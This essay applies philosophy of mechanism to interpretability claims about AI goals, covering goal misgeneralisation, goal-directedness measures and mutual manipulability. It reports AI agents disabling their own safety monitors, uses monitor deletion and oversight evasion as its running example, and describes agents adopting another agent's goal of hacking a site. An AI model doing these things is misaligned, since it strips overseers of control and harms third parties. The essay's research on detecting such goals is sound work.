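# Mechanistic Explanation Standards for Interpretability Claims About Model Goals

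## Mechanisms, neural networks and claims about goals

Mechanistic interpretability examines the computations inside artificial neural networks to explain how they produce their behaviour. Developers design a network's training, but nobody plans the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore have to investigate a finished model much as biologists investigate an organism. Some of their findings concern goals. For example, a pattern of activity may seem to show what goal a model is pursuing, or that the model is hiding its goal. Philosophers of science have long asked whether a finding about a part explains what the whole does, and the movement called the new mechanism has developed the most detailed answers.

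According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, and said this could be "benign" over-persistence. The company could not yet tell whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

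Both accounts fit the behaviour, but they attribute it to different aims and lead to different predictions. If an agent switches off a monitor because it is too eager to finish a job, a clear instruction to leave monitors alone should help a good deal. If it is trying to escape notice, the same instruction might only change how it does so.

### Where a behaviour comes from and what it consists of

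Someone who asks why an agent did something may want either of two kinds of explanation, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984. Craver, Glennan and Povich build on his distinction in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. An etiological explanation gives the earlier causes of an event. A constitutive explanation gives the parts and activities that make up the event as it happens. For an AI model, the etiological explanation describes which data and rewards it was trained on, and in what order. The constitutive explanation describes what happens inside the trained model between the prompt and the response.

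Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want the field to spend far more effort on studying how models develop their behaviour. They grant that it is useful to know why a finished model gave a certain output, especially for companies that must vouch for a product, but they consider this question scientifically limited compared with why the model developed the behaviour at all. One of their examples is selective neurons, which respond to only one class of output. These looked like promising units of explanation until Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that they harm a network's performance. Two years later, Ranadive and colleagues found that they are left over from the early stages of training. A researcher who had looked only at the finished network could easily have credited such a neuron with a function it did not have.

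A model's training history gives limited evidence about its goals. A company that rewards its agents for completed jobs has some reason to expect agents that push through obstacles. It has much less evidence about whether a particular agent treats a monitor as one more obstacle or as an observer to evade, because that kind of training could in principle produce either. Probes, directions and circuits are findings about the model as it is now, so a claim about goals that rests on them is a constitutive claim and must meet constitutive standards.

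### The worm that backs away

Craver and colleagues illustrate constitutive explanation with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which reverses when someone touches its head. Receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, pass the signal through intervening networks to motor neurons, which drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. This is one of very few animal behaviours that neuroscientists understand from start to finish.

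The reversal is the phenomenon, or the behaviour to be explained. It is defined by its starting conditions (a touch on the head) and its outcome (backward movement). The mechanism is the set of parts whose organised activities are responsible for the phenomenon, and each of these parts is a component. The neuron ALML is a component of the reversal mechanism, but a cell in the worm's gut may contribute nothing to the reversal, even though it is also part of the worm. Components are constitutively relevant to the phenomenon, which experimenters try to establish by interfering with a part while they observe the phenomenon, and by triggering the phenomenon while they observe the part.

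A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver and colleagues deny that there is such a thing as the mechanism of the worm, or of its nervous system. They compare a mechanism without its activity to a stopped clock, whose working parts can be identified only by thinking of it running. Likewise, "the mechanism of a language model" has no meaning until someone names a behaviour, such as declining to help with a poison, which starts with a request and ends with a refusal. By this standard, a claim to have found a model's goal is incomplete until it specifies which behaviour the goal is supposed to explain.

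The worm example may also make mechanisms seem too tidy. Craver and colleagues warn that the stages between input and output can resemble a rope of entwined fibres more than a chain of separate links, with branches, redundancy and parts that act more than once. Neural networks often have these features.

### What there is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose steps are grouped into layers. Each step turns one list of numbers into the next, in a way determined by the network's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a particular input. They change with every word, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. A neuron in such a network is a single unit whose activation is one number.

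Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token they keep a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of one layer as a sum, which in words (and leaving out some rescaling) comes to this:

*stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

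Attention mainly moves information from one token to another. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, it might bring the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model has to produce "are" as the next word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information in each token's list separately and often retrieves facts. Since every layer adds to the stream, its content at any depth equals the initial encoding of the text plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks. Researchers can therefore break down that sum to study what each block contributed.

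The simplest arrangement would be one neuron for each concept. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" would have a large activation when the current word is "blue" and an activation close to zero otherwise, and changing that activation by hand would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons, however, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions or patterns in activations that they take to represent something. A direction combines many neurons in fixed proportions, and a network can use the same neurons in many directions. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and that the feature causally affect how the concept shows up in behaviour. A circuit is a group of features or larger parts, together with the connections that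 carry information between them.

### Four basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. They might run the model on a thousand sentences, half of them in the past tense, save the activations at one layer, and train the probe to sort the sentences by tense. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, information about tense is present at that layer, but the model may not use it.

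In ablation, researchers remove or zero part of the network's activity while it runs. They could silence one attention head, a subunit of the attention block, and see whether the model still chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Barez and colleagues turn the result into a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. If accuracy drops from 90% to 30%, the score is about 0.67. The group also recommends ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, which is sensible because almost any damage will lower performance somewhat.

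Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copy the activations at one layer and one token from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "Rome", the answer depends on something in the copied activations.

Steering means adding a chosen vector, which is a list of numbers of the same length as the stream, to the activations in order to change behaviour. The best-known case is refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared activations on requests that a model refuses with activations on requests that it answers, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

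*refusal direction = average activation on refused requests − average activation on answered requests*

Researchers can make a model much more or much less likely to refuse by adding or removing this direction. However, an added vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as a mechanistic explanation on its own.

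### Mechanists turn to AI

Interpretability researchers were running experiments like those in biology before philosophers of mechanism paid much attention. Kästner and Crook (2024) made the comparison with biology explicit in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that most research on explainable AI matches single methods to single contexts and leaves unexplained how the whole system works. They mention CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text, which mistakes an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this, and a method that marks the label as influential does not explain why the model relies on labels. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to predict.

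Kästner and Crook recommend the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences. Investigators break a phenomenon into sub-functions (decomposition), assign those to parts of the system (localisation), and then try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Their model case is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated the images that excite each neuron most, sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, and traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input. To test the rival hypothesis that the neurons respond to a limited stock of familiar curved objects, the team used artificial curves and found that changing their fill and colour made no difference. Finally, one team member set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the same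 design. This network responded to images in much the same way as the original circuit, which has about 50,000 parameters.

Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. That seems right for curves, but curves are an easy case because everyone agrees on what they are and anyone can draw as many as a study needs. Nobody can produce a thousand clear instances of an agent wanting to escape oversight, so good technique will not extend the method to goals unless somebody first settles what would count as a goal.

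Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take up that conceptual work in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They agree that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, and they argue that some of its open problems are partly conceptual. For example, some researchers use "feature" to mean something inside the model, such as a direction, while others use it to mean a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the two as the vehicle of a representation and its content.

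The same paper also distinguishes the content of a mental state from the attitude taken toward it, which matters more for claims about goals. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending it to be on fire, although the content is identical. So a researcher who knows for certain that a direction encodes "the monitor is off" still doesn't know whether the model expects the monitor to be off, has noticed that it is off, or aims for it to be off. The usual philosophical definition of deception requires an intention, and Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions in the relevant sense.

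Such distinctions have helped experimenters in at least one case. Williams and colleagues give the example of the search for "beliefs" in language models. Early studies trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described the result as the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it in a way that suits its content. The objection led to better experiments, in which Marks and Tegmark (2024) used new datasets and intervened on the activations to check that the model used them. Researchers have made less progress on the parallel question about intentions, which Williams and colleagues describe as under-investigated.

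### Two ways of going wrong

Goal-directed behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that reaches an outcome across varied circumstances and depends on the system wanting that outcome. A finding about the inside of a network may explain such behaviour, or it may only describe something that accompanies it. The tools above make it easy to make two mistakes when deciding which is the case.

One mistake is to treat a correlate, which varies with the phenomenon but does not help produce it, as a component of the mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recall that researchers in earlier studies were tempted to conclude from a successful probe that a model uses the information the probe recovers. But a probe that predicts quite reliably when a coding agent is about to delete a monitor may be detecting only that the file the agent is reading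 mentions monitoring.

The other mistake is to treat a component as a goal. Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a part matters to a behaviour without showing what the part does. Silencing the worm's touch neurons should stop it from backing away from a tap on the head, but no one would identify those neurons with a desire to avoid harm. Similarly, suppose that ablating a feature stops the agent from deleting the monitor. The agent might use that feature to find the monitoring code in the file, which it would need to do whether it was trying to evade oversight or only tidying up.

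## Goal-directed behaviour as the thing to be explained

If ablating a feature stops an agent from deleting a monitor, what the feature explains depends on what the agent does in other situations. The agent might also delete monitors that don't obstruct its job, or files that obstruct its job but monitor nothing. "The agent wants to escape oversight" specifies neither starting conditions nor an outcome, so it is hard to say which experiments on the feature would be evidence for or against it. A usable statement of the phenomenon would be that the agent switches the monitor off when it could finish its job with the monitor running.

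The words after "rather than" give the contrast, which is an outcome the agent could have reached but did not. Contrasts matter because almost any single success fits many goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese in the top right corner may be after cheese, or it may simply go to that corner every time. To tell these apart, someone has to move the cheese. If the mouse is after cheese, the following relation should hold:

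*cheese at place x → mouse ends at place x (and not at the old corner), for many different x*

Stating the behaviour this way also rules out a mechanism that only drives the mouse up and to the right, because any mechanism that explains the relation must carry information about where the cheese is now.

### Two goals that coincide in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their best-known result uses the video game CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the end required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the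 end of the level as skilfully as before. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Similarly, a simulated mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

Counting coins alone would have hidden the result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that ignored the coin and picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned an interest in coins.

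Missing the coin doesn't show that an agent has a different goal either, because an incompetent agent would miss it too. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid, that it was heading for some square or that it was following a fixed program with no target. The probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

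Even "go to the end" was ambiguous, because the coin had always been next to a wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This behaviour shows that the agent's goal was not to reach the wall, but someone who had looked inside the network for a representation of value could have concluded that it was. The critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest values when the agent was just short of the wall.

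Small changes in training can remove the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level went on to find them anywhere. The coin example remains standard, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

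### Dennett's stance and a measure built on it

In an influential account, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to something is justified to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. Taking what he called the intentional stance means treating the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what serves those desires if the beliefs are true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, but the mathematical answer it proposes still needs precise definitions of "goal" and "belief".

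The stance is easier to use on animals than on language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's desires in most situations, so an observer can work back from its actions to its beliefs. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its desires and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two predict the same actions.

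MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's choices: that the agent is pursuing a given goal, and that it is choosing at random. A utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, represents the goal. In slightly simplified notation:

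*MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log 1/n ) ]*

Here d is the agent's choice, s is what it can observe, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour, and Σ sums over its decisions. p(d | s) is the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to the choice. An agent may pursue a goal well or badly, so the hypothesis covers a family of predictions, one for each level of success. Each prediction is as random as its level of success allows, which avoids adding assumptions beyond the goal. "Max" picks the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour.

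Take a mouse with cheese on its left or right, which goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction in the family also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer comes out in bits:

*0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.72*

A coin flip would score log 0.5, or −1. The mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores a full bit, the most that a single two-way choice can provide. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

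A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit, because the formula measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour has nothing to do with the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it. A more serious limitation is that MEG depends on the situations in which it is measured. On the CoinRun training levels, the utility functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end assign the same values to the same runs, so they must get the same score. The formula can separate the two goals only after the coin is moved.

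The choice of variables also affects the score. If the utility functions are flexible enough, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. They treat a score as evidence from one particular set of variables, and a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right set.

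### Ability and the use of ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want cheese badly and still score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

*goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score possible with the model's abilities − random score)*

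In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. To find out what the model could achieve, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose a random pair averages 15 cm, the simulated builder reaches 18 cm and the model's own towers reach 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness would be (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

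The group tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Longer prompts did not explain most of the shortfall. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

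Goal-directedness scores also diverged from task success. In another task, the models knew the heights of the blocks and had to plan two towers of roughly equal height, then build them despite random disruptions. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at carrying out a plan when tested on that alone but did no better than the others on the full task, which lowered their scores.

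The drop in measurements is a well-defined phenomenon for a mechanist to explain. The model and the kind of block stay the same and only the surrounding task changes, so a researcher can ask what differs inside the model. Whether the drop reflects a lack of motivation is less clear. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those goals very effectively.

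### Devaluing the outcome

Moving the cheese tests whether behaviour reaches an outcome across varied circumstances. Goal-directed behaviour also depends on the outcome being wanted, which moving the cheese does not test. Animal psychologists test this through outcome devaluation, making an outcome less attractive and seeing whether the animal still works for it. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who taught animals a simple task for a reward, such as pressing a lever, and then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Animals with only moderate training pressed less when they got the lever back.

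In the final test the lever delivers no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant. A drop in pressing must come from what the rat already knew about the result of pressing, together with its new dislike of the food. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that experimenters compare these rats with others that received the same food and drug on separate days. A rat that presses less than the comparison rats is acting for a goal. If it keeps pressing for food it would now refuse, the pressing is a habit triggered by the situation.

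The amount of practice does not reliably predict whether an animal's behaviour will be goal-directed or habitual. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can create a habit when the lever works throughout a session, but rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. With tones this short, habits formed when every tone brought food but not when only half of them did. The amount of reward an AI agent received in training is therefore also unlikely to show whether its behaviour is goal-directed.

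The test can also fail because the outcome has not lost its value. In several human experiments, participants ate one food until they were full and then kept pressing a key for it, which some researchers took as evidence of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most participants responded in a goal-directed way, and apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change in value.

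Applying the test to AI agents takes some care. The CoinRun agent sees only the pixels on the screen, not the reward, so an experimenter has no obvious way to make the coin worthless to it without retraining it. By the animal psychologists' standard, nobody knows whether the agent runs right to get there or out of something like habit.

An agent that takes instructions is easier to test, because an experimenter can tell it that the outcome no longer matters. However, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, warn that a language model may respond as people do only because its training text describes how people respond. They distinguish describing a state to a model from letting the state arise from the results of the model's own actions. In a fairer devaluation test, the agent might discover during a separate task that the reports it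 usually fetches are useless, and the experimenter would then check whether it still fetches them. The natural control would be an identical copy of the agent that never made the discovery, a closer match than is possible in experiments with rats.

An agent could pass the test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that it could pass with a successor representation, a stored forecast of which situations tend to follow from the current one. When an outcome loses its value, the agent can combine the new value with the old forecast and change its behaviour without working through the steps ahead.

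### Black holes, kinds of cheese and rival mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of this kind cannot be objective, and much of their case rests on variations on the mouse example. In the simplest, the maze contains no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so MEG scores every behaviour zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then the highest possible score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But a score of zero means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, which seems right for a maze without cheese.

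In a harder case, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour again looks the same as optimal behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome here depends on how the case is modelled, since the mouse can choose its route.

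The definition of MEG settles this case without the proof. If every choice leads to the same utility, only one level of success is possible, and the most random behaviour at that level is a coin flip. The goal hypothesis then gives the same predictions as chance, so the score is zero even for a mouse that always goes left. Redefining the outcome as "entering the hole from the left" would give the same mouse a full bit, but that is a claim about a different goal. A contrastive statement of the phenomenon makes the difference explicit because it has to name an outcome other than the black hole that the mouse could have reached, and this maze has none. The mouse may still want to reach black holes, but showing that would require a maze where it could avoid them.

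A better objection is that the same behaviour can fit goals of different granularity. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the general question of how anyone can distinguish a goal with several conditions from one with those conditions plus another.

The contrastive answer is to build a case in which the extra condition fails and the others hold. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, training 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then offering each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Shape generally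 mattered more than colour in their agents, contrary to what the earlier result would suggest.

Experimenters cannot test every possible condition, but Brown and Young's results suggest that, at least in simple mazes, an agent's preferences can be orderly enough to predict its choices between untested pairs of objects. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and those scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting. Experiments still cannot settle a distinction that makes no difference in any available environment, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese or legal title to it. Contrasts therefore narrow down a goal without fully specifying it. The claim that an agent pursues the coin rather than the end of the level can be definite and well supported even if it remains open whether the agent pursues that particular coin or any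 round yellow object.

Measures can also pick up a narrower goal than the one intended. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for reaching any square in a strip. As the strip grew longer, evidence that the agent was pursuing the whole strip weakened, because success became easier. Evidence that it was pursuing some goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those. To test the narrower description, an experimenter could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent went to the others. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* when they left a useless key in a grid world.

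Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard complicate the example by adding a second mouse. If both mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. The standard causal models assume a single agent in an otherwise random environment, and calculations for several agents quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

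An experimenter can avoid much of this by replacing the second mouse with a scripted one, which makes it part of the environment, and then comparing how the first mouse behaves with and without a rival. A mouse that walks away from the cheese only when a rival is watching gives better evidence of a bluff than any single run could. But the result holds only for the scripts that someone has tried, and a real rival would adapt. This gap matters in practice. *Math for AI safety* describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. Comparing an agent's behaviour with and without the other agent's message can show whether the message changes how it acts, but such comparisons do not by themselves provide a method for attributing goals within a large group whose members keep influencing one another.

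### Whether there is a fact about goals

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. If Dennett is right, several goal attributions can be equally valid as long as each predicts well in its own context, and there is no further fact about which is the real goal. They also argue against looking for goals inside networks, partly because different networks could implement the same goal differently. They would keep the measures, but want researchers to use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents.

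Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which they take to suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property. This is fairly weak support for realism about goals. They tested eight models in a single world of blocks, and would ideally want hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. The stable order does suggest that something about the models is stable, but that something could be a trained preference for short answers.

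Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion goes further than their argument supports. A car's speed depends on the reference frame, but that does not leave it up to the observer. Likewise, a result about goals depends on which alternatives the experimenter offered, but once those are fixed, the agent either goes through the permeable wall or it does not. Mechanists are used to this kind of dependence. On Craver and colleagues' account, investigators choose which phenomenon to explain, but which parts are responsible for it is a matter of fact.

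Instrumentalists and realists still disagree about whether one of two goal attributions could be the true one if both predict the same behaviour in every situation. An instrumentalist thinks there is nothing left to discover. A realist may hope that the agent's internal workings settle the question, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables it is pursuing. Researchers can explain why an agent goes to the corner rather than the cheese without resolving this dispute. But a researcher who claims to have discovered a model's "true goal", without contrasting it with a specific alternative, has taken the realist's side and needs more than behavioural evidence.

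## Constitutive relevance and mutual manipulability

Once a researcher has specified a phenomenon, such as an agent switching off its monitor when it could have finished its job with the monitor running, they need to find the parts of the network that belong to the phenomenon's mechanism. Thousands of activations will differ between runs with and without this behavior, but many of them may not influence it. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a component's activity and the phenomenon it helps make up, so a theory of this relation should help the researcher decide which activations to include in the mechanism.

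Carl Craver gave the term "constitutive relevance" its current meaning in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, which holds that a good constitutive explanation describes all the relevant parts and activities, and only those. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), list what most mechanists accept about the relation. The phenomenon supervenes on its components, meaning that it cannot change unless at least one component changes, although a component can change while the phenomenon stays the same. Components are parts of the phenomenon in space and time, and a part that never makes a difference to the phenomenon is not a component. Most mechanists also deny that the relation is causal. A cause is separate from its effect and comes before it, whereas a component is active within the phenomenon while it occurs.

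### Parts that are not components

When someone performs a mental task, blood flow in the brain changes, and MRI scanners can detect this. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's argument that the extra blood flow is not part of the mechanism for the task, because preventing it would not stop the person from performing the task. Craver called such correlates sterile effects, which a component causes but which do not help produce the phenomenon.

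Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) uses a moving car to distinguish components from sterile effects and isolated parts. The engine, the transmission and the turning wheels are components of the car's movement. The air conditioning is a sterile effect, although it often starts and stops with the car because it runs off the engine. The ashtray is an isolated part with no causal connection to the mechanism. A crash could still stop the car and bend the ashtray at the same moment, so seeing the two change together once would be weak evidence that the ashtray is a component.

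A standing condition is something the phenomenon needs but that does not change when the phenomenon is triggered. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), cites Craver's example of people completing a word from its first few letters. Their hearts have to be beating, but changing how they complete the word cannot change their heartbeat. The brain's ordinary blood supply is presumably a standing condition too, even though the extra flow during a task is a sterile effect, so it matters which activity of a part a claim is about.

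A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" could contain parts of every type:

- The attention head that carries the plural from "keys" to "cabinet" is a component if the choice of verb depends on it.
- A feature that stores the same information so that the model can write "they" in the next sentence is a sterile effect. It is active whenever the model chooses "are" but has no influence on that choice.
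- A feature that tracks sentence length is a mere correlate if the plural sentences in the researcher's dataset happen to be longer.
- A constant that the network adds to the stream whatever the text is a standing condition. Removing it might ruin the model's grammar, but changing "keys" to "key" leaves it as it was.
- A neuron that responds only to French is an isolated part.

For claims about goals, sterile effects are probably the most misleading of these. A feature might be active every time an agent deletes a monitor, because the agent will later have to report the deletion. Someone who found that feature could easily mistake it for an intention to escape oversight.

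### Craver's criterion

Craver's test for components is mutual manipulability (MM). In his notation, X is a part and φ its activity, while S is the whole and ψ the behaviour to be explained. As Craver and colleagues restate it, three conditions together are enough to show that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

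The changes have to occur under the conditions that the request for explanation is about. They also have to be ideal interventions, an idea Craver took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one variable with respect to another changes the first and overrides its other causes. It affects the second, if at all, only through the first, and is statistically independent of anything else that causes the second by another route. The two conditions on manipulability then become:

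*if an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁)*

*if an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁)*

Neuroscientists silence or stimulate a part to test whether changing it changes the behaviour, and they record from the part while the animal acts to test whether changing the behaviour changes the part. Interpretability researchers use ablation, patching and steering for the first test. For the second, they record activations on prompts that do and don't trigger the behaviour.

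Craver gave a separate criterion for irrelevance: a part is irrelevant if neither kind of manipulation works. That leaves a gap where only one of them works, as the model's verb choice illustrates:

| Part of the model | Changing the part changes the verb | Changing the subject's number changes the part | Verdict under MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that carries the plural | Yes | Yes | Component |
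| Feature stored for a later "they" | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Constant added whatever the text | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Neuron for French | No | No | Irrelevant |

Sterile effects and standing conditions both fall into the gap. Researchers most need help with these parts, since a part that responds to nothing and affects nothing is unlikely to mislead anyone.

### Sufficient, or necessary as well?

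Whether MM can rule parts out depends on its logical form, which philosophers have argued about for years. Let B mean that changing the part changes the phenomenon, T that changing the phenomenon changes the part, and R that the part is constitutively relevant. Craver made two claims:

*if B and T, then R*

*if neither B nor T, then not R*

Baumgartner and Casini (2017) took these together as a complete definition, which would make MM necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues reply that this would follow only if the second claim began "if not both B and T". They add that Craver repeatedly called MM a sufficient condition, offered his own counterexamples to its necessity, and called it only a suitable starting point.

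Craver and colleagues are right that the second claim implies only that a component must satisfy at least one of B and T. But in 2025 Baumgartner and Casini made a better argument, based on how Craver used the criterion. Craver excluded blood flow because it fails B, although it satisfies T, and that inference requires the stronger reading. His aim of distinguishing good explanations from bad ones by whether they include all and only the components also requires that reading, because a merely sufficient condition can never show that an explanation includes too much.

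However, the stronger reading can wrongly exclude components that have a backup. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma on its own. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes over and the concentration stays normal. Each kidney therefore fails B, though hardly anyone would conclude that kidneys are not part of the mechanism.

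If ablating a feature doesn't change behaviour, the feature could therefore be a sterile effect, like the extra blood flow, or a component with a backup, like a kidney. One way to find out is to ablate it together with whatever might be compensating for it. If the feature has a backup, this should change the behaviour, just as removing both kidneys stops the regulation. Ablating any number of sterile effects would leave the behaviour unchanged.

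### The incoherence objection

Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini have a more basic objection, which is that nobody could ever carry out the experiments that MM calls for. Baumgartner and Gebharter set it out in detail, using four assumptions:

1. A phenomenon cannot change without a change in at least one of its components.
2. Phenomena and their components do not cause each other.
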